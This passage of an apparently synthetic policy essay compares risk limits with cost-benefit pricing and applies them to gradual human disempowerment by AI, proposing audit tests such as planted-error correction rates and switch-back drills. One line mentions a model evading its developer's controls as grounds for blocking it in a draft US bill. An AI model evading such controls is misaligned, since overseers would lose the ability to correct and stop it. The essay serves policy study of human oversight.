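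The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *2025 Review of key capital settings* (2025) estimates the net benefit of the final decision at 0.12% of GDP a year, with a range from −0.02% to 0.19%. The central estimate assumes that a major crisis costs 63% of GDP, the Basel Committee's figure from 2010. The 0.15% loss from more frequent bank failures cancels the 0.15% gain from cheaper loans, so almost all of the net benefit is money that would otherwise have gone to the banks' Australian owners.

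The central bank now aims for a "low (but not extremely low)" likelihood of failure. This wording is too vague to test a capital ratio against, whereas anyone could ask whether a ratio met the earlier 1-in-200 limit, even if the answer depended on a model.

### Britain's switch from damage to targets

British climate policy shows how a government can derive a price from a limit. Until 2009 the government valued each tonne of greenhouse gas by the damage it was expected to do. The Department of Energy and Climate Change dropped this method in *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009) because estimates of the damage ranged from zero to more than £1,000 per tonne of carbon and left out effects that were hard to quantify, such as mass migration from flooded countries.

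By then Parliament had set a target of cutting emissions to 80% below 1990 levels by 2050. To arrive at that target, an expert committee had first judged that warming by 2100 should stay as close as possible to 2°C on the central estimate, and that the chance of reaching 4°C should stay below 1%. It then looked for global emissions paths that met both conditions and worked out Britain's contribution.

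The department replaced the damage estimate with the cost of the most expensive measure needed to meet the target. Suppose the target requires a cut of 10 million tonnes. Insulation can cut 4 million at £20 a tonne, heat pumps another 4 million at £60 and new factory equipment 4 million at £150. Britain needs all of the first two and half of the third, so the carbon value is £150 a tonne. A road that adds 1,000 tonnes of emissions then has £150,000 counted against it. If the target were 8 million tonnes, the carbon value would be £60 a tonne, although each tonne would do the same damage.

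The old method valued a tonne emitted in 2020 at about £33, while the new one valued it at £60 if it was emitted outside the European carbon market. Britain has since tightened its target to net zero, and the value for 2025 is £273 a tonne, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025). Officials also test their results using values 50% higher and 50% lower.

The energy economist Dieter Helm reviewed the change for the government. In *Peer Review Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009), he agreed that the new method was right for finding the cheapest way to meet a target, but pointed out that it could not show whether the target was sensible. If emitting a tonne did far less damage than it cost to avoid, the target would be too strict, so the government still needed damage estimates as a check. Watkiss (2009), in *Peer Review of the Proposed Revised Approach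 to Carbon Valuation*, called the switch pragmatic, because the targets had not been based on damage estimates.

Human control is harder to treat this way because it has no common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whether it comes from a car or a power station, so a government can use one target and one value for the whole economy. But keeping control over parole decisions does not make up for losing control over taxes. A government would need separate limits for different kinds of decision, and the cost of meeting one would be a poor guide to the others.

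### Laws that put a limit before costs

Some US laws forbid regulators to weigh costs when they set a limit. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set air-quality standards that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the law did not allow the agency to consider costs when setting these standards, rejecting businesses' argument that it should have considered the cost of its standards for ozone and fine particles. States can consider costs afterwards, when they choose which factories and vehicles to control.

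That doesn't remove the need for judgement. If ozone does some harm even at low levels, no standard above zero is perfectly safe, and the EPA has to decide how much harm is acceptable. The law only prevents it from giving the cost to industry as its reason.

Workplace safety law uses a different test, which considers costs only in deciding whether a standard is feasible. It requires the standard that best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible". In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court held that "feasible" meant capable of being done, so the regulator did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. A rule can be expensive and still feasible, provided the industry as a whole can survive it. Applying this test to AI would ease the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the same rule would bind every company.

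But a feasibility test has a serious weakness when harms are slow. In a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, the Court required the regulator to show a significant risk before it could act. The leading opinion suggested a 1-in-1,000 chance of death might well count as significant and a one-in-a-billion chance would not. Nobody can estimate such a probability for the loss of democratic responsiveness.

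Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI outright, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment and systems that infer workers' emotions for anything other than medical or safety reasons. A company can't defend a banned system by showing that it is profitable or popular. The Act's ban on manipulative techniques is narrower, because it covers only those that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

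The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. After this year's delay, the duty applies from December 2027 at the earliest. The Act does not specify how many mistakes overseers have to catch. A company could therefore give its overseers all these powers and they could still miss most errors, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did.

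### What could a limit on disempowerment name?

A limit such as "no more than a 1-in-200 chance of losing self-government" would be useless, since nobody could tell whether a country met it. New Zealand's central bank was able to turn its own probability limit into a capital ratio, which supervisors can measure. A limit on disempowerment would have to be stated as something measurable from the start.

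| Limit | What a regulator could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| People make certain decisions | Whether officials correct planted errors in the AI's advice | Decisions shaped earlier, by what the AI chose to show them |
| Anyone can appeal to a person | How long appeals take and how often they succeed | Harm that nobody can trace to one decision |
| Staff can take over from the AI | Whether they manage it in an unannounced test | Skills that many offices lose at the same time |
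| Approval to use the AI expires | Whether the office stopped or won a new approval | Renewals that become routine |

Parliament might require that people decide prison sentences, tax rates and the use of force. An official's signature would do little to prove that a person had decided, because officials might sign whatever the AI system recommended. The regulator could test this by planting 200 errors in a year's cases and requiring officials to correct at least 80% of them. If they corrected only 78, or 39%, they would no longer really be making the decisions, and the office would have to improve its checks or stop using the system.

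In many cases, European data protection law already lets people appeal a fully automated decision that seriously affects them by asking for human intervention. To check whether appeals work, a regulator could give a sample of them to a second official who has not seen the AI's answer. If second officials overturn 20% of the decisions and the usual reviewers overturn 2%, the usual reviewers are probably deferring to the system.

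Requiring a tested ability to switch back protects option value directly. A benefits office might have to run without AI for a week, twice a year, and still pay every urgent claim on time. It could employ 100 extra caseworkers for £4 million a year, or train officials from other departments as a reserve for £2.5 million. If either would let it pass the test, the office picks the reserve because it is cheaper. The Bank of England does something similar when it examines whether banks could go through resolution.

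If approval for an AI system expires after three years, its supporters have to make the case for keeping it, whereas without an expiry date, citizens who want officials back have to persuade a government that has grown used to AI. Regulators could start with a few offices and expand only at renewal, much as Guerreiro and colleagues propose for new AI systems. But an expiry date does little if the government can't switch back, because a government that has lost its caseworkers has to renew.

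These tests would show whether people still controlled particular decisions, but not how likely the country was to lose self-government. The Basel Committee had six models linking capital to the chance of a crisis, but no model links an 80% correction rate to how well a government responds to its citizens. A government could also meet all four limits while drawing most of its revenue from AI companies, one of the main routes to disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Limits on delegation would have to be combined with other protections, such as a tax system that still depends on citizens.

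### Could a slow loss meet the tests in US bills?

Congress is considering several ways to regulate the most advanced AI models, but none was law as of 4 December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares a revised version with two other proposals. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has written a fourth proposal and circulated it among lawmakers.

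| Proposal | Status | Main test or power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Audits and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Put forward by Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
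| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | A block only for an imminent catastrophic risk |

Anthropic's draft bill has the most precise test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

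Suppose a model allows 30 states to replace the caseworkers who decide benefit claims. It works as intended, spending falls and nobody is hurt. Over ten years, the states lose the ability to run the service without it. This harm would not meet any part of the test. The closest of the three causes is a model evading its developer's controls, but this model does what its developer and the states want. The harm is never imminent, and it looks like a saving when measured in dollars.

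A narrow test lets companies predict when the government might intervene and makes it hard for officials to block a model for political reasons. An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's proposals "sensible policies". The journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Even a test that worked perfectly for sudden catastrophes would not cover a slow loss of control.

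The MONITOR Act would put the burden on the developer, who could not release an advanced model without approval. A regulator could in principle ask how the model would affect people's control over institutions. But each model might add only a little to a loss that builds up over many models and thousands of decisions to use them, so each could win approval. The FRONTIER Act's audits might produce useful evidence, but its power to block would depend on what counts as dangerous.

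Senate negotiators were also working on a duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Courts usually apply such a duty by asking whether a company could have foreseen an injury and whether its carelessness caused it. That test is hard to apply to a slow loss of human influence, which has no obvious victim and too many causes. The SAFE AI Act's possible limit on how fast capabilities grow comes closest to a risk limit, since it could give institutions time to adapt without requiring proof that a particular model would harm them. But it wouldn't stop a benefits office from handing all its work to an existing model.

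All these proposals would mainly regulate the companies that build AI, but the losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe depend just as much on the institutions that use it. A state could require its own benefits office to pass a switch-back test without waiting for Congress.

### Does a limit only hide a price?

Choosing a limit still implies a price, as an economist can show by working backwards. In the Basel Committee's figures, a limit of 1 in 100 requires a capital ratio of 11% and a limit of 1 in 200 requires 13%. The extra two points cost 0.18% of GDP a year and cut the annual chance of a crisis by half a percentage point. The stricter limit is therefore worth its cost only if a crisis costs at least:

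0.18% ÷ 0.5% = 36% of a year's GDP

Economists can compare that 36% with estimates of what banking crises have cost. A switch-back test that costs £2.5 million a year also implies a price, but they have nothing to compare that price with. Helm's warning about climate targets applies even more strongly to AI limits, because a limit might be far too strict or far too weak and nobody could calculate which.

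Defenders can accept this and still prefer a limit, because people who would never agree on a price may agree on a rule. One voter may want a right of appeal because AI systems make mistakes, and another because a family deserves an answer from a person. Legislators can also reconsider once they know the cost, for example if the switch-back test turned out to cost £2.5 billion.

If Parliament can reconsider the limit, costs still influence it in the end, but Parliament weighs them instead of each office. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, each of the 20 offices can decide that its own reviewers aren't worth keeping, and together they can dismiss all of them. The best argument for limits on disempowerment is that an office can look for a cheaper way to comply but can't exempt itself.

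### Who should set the limit, and would it last?

In New Zealand, Parliament gave the central bank the power to set capital requirements. The central bank's board now decides how much risk to accept, but must consider the finance minister's instructions. *Willis holds trump card* (Partridge, 2025) argued that elected politicians should have the stronger role, and that the minister could direct the board towards a 1-in-100 limit. The argument has some force, because experts can show what a limit would cost but not how much danger people should accept. But ministers face elections every few years, and a banking crisis may be decades away.

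Britain divided the work differently on climate change, with experts proposing a target and Parliament making it law. The same arrangement would suit limits on AI, because citizens, more than engineers or economists, should decide how much self-government to give up. But a legislature that had already stopped responding to its citizens could not be trusted to set the limit, so legislators would need to set it before the problem became serious.

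A regulator that sets a limit can later relax it. New Zealand dropped its limit less than six years after the final decision, before the capital it required was fully in place. Costs can influence a limit even when the law forbids regulators to consider them. In 2011 President Obama, citing the burden of regulation while the economy was recovering, asked the EPA to withdraw a stricter ozone standard that it had drafted.

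Cost-benefit analysis did not prevent loosening under similar pressure either. The Bank of England, which had always weighed costs against benefits, lowered its benchmark in the same month that New Zealand made its final decision. Some loosening is also reasonable. New Zealand had introduced deposit insurance and strengthened its powers over failing banks since 2019, and a limit that could never change would preserve protections but also prevent regulators from correcting mistakes.

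A limit at least makes it easier to see when a regulator loosens a standard. New Zealand's central bank had to announce that it was dropping the 1-in-200 figure, publish its estimate of the extra cost of crises and release the reports of advisers who disagreed. A benefits office that gradually stopped checking an AI system's work would not have to announce anything. A legislature could make loosening even more visible by letting regulators tighten a limit on their own but requiring a public vote to loosen it, with the old and new limits stated in numbers.

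A limit on delegation that is too loose may also be harder to correct than one that is too strict. A country that sets too strict a limit loses some output and can relax the limit the following year, whereas people under too loose a limit may lose the skills or the political influence to tighten it.
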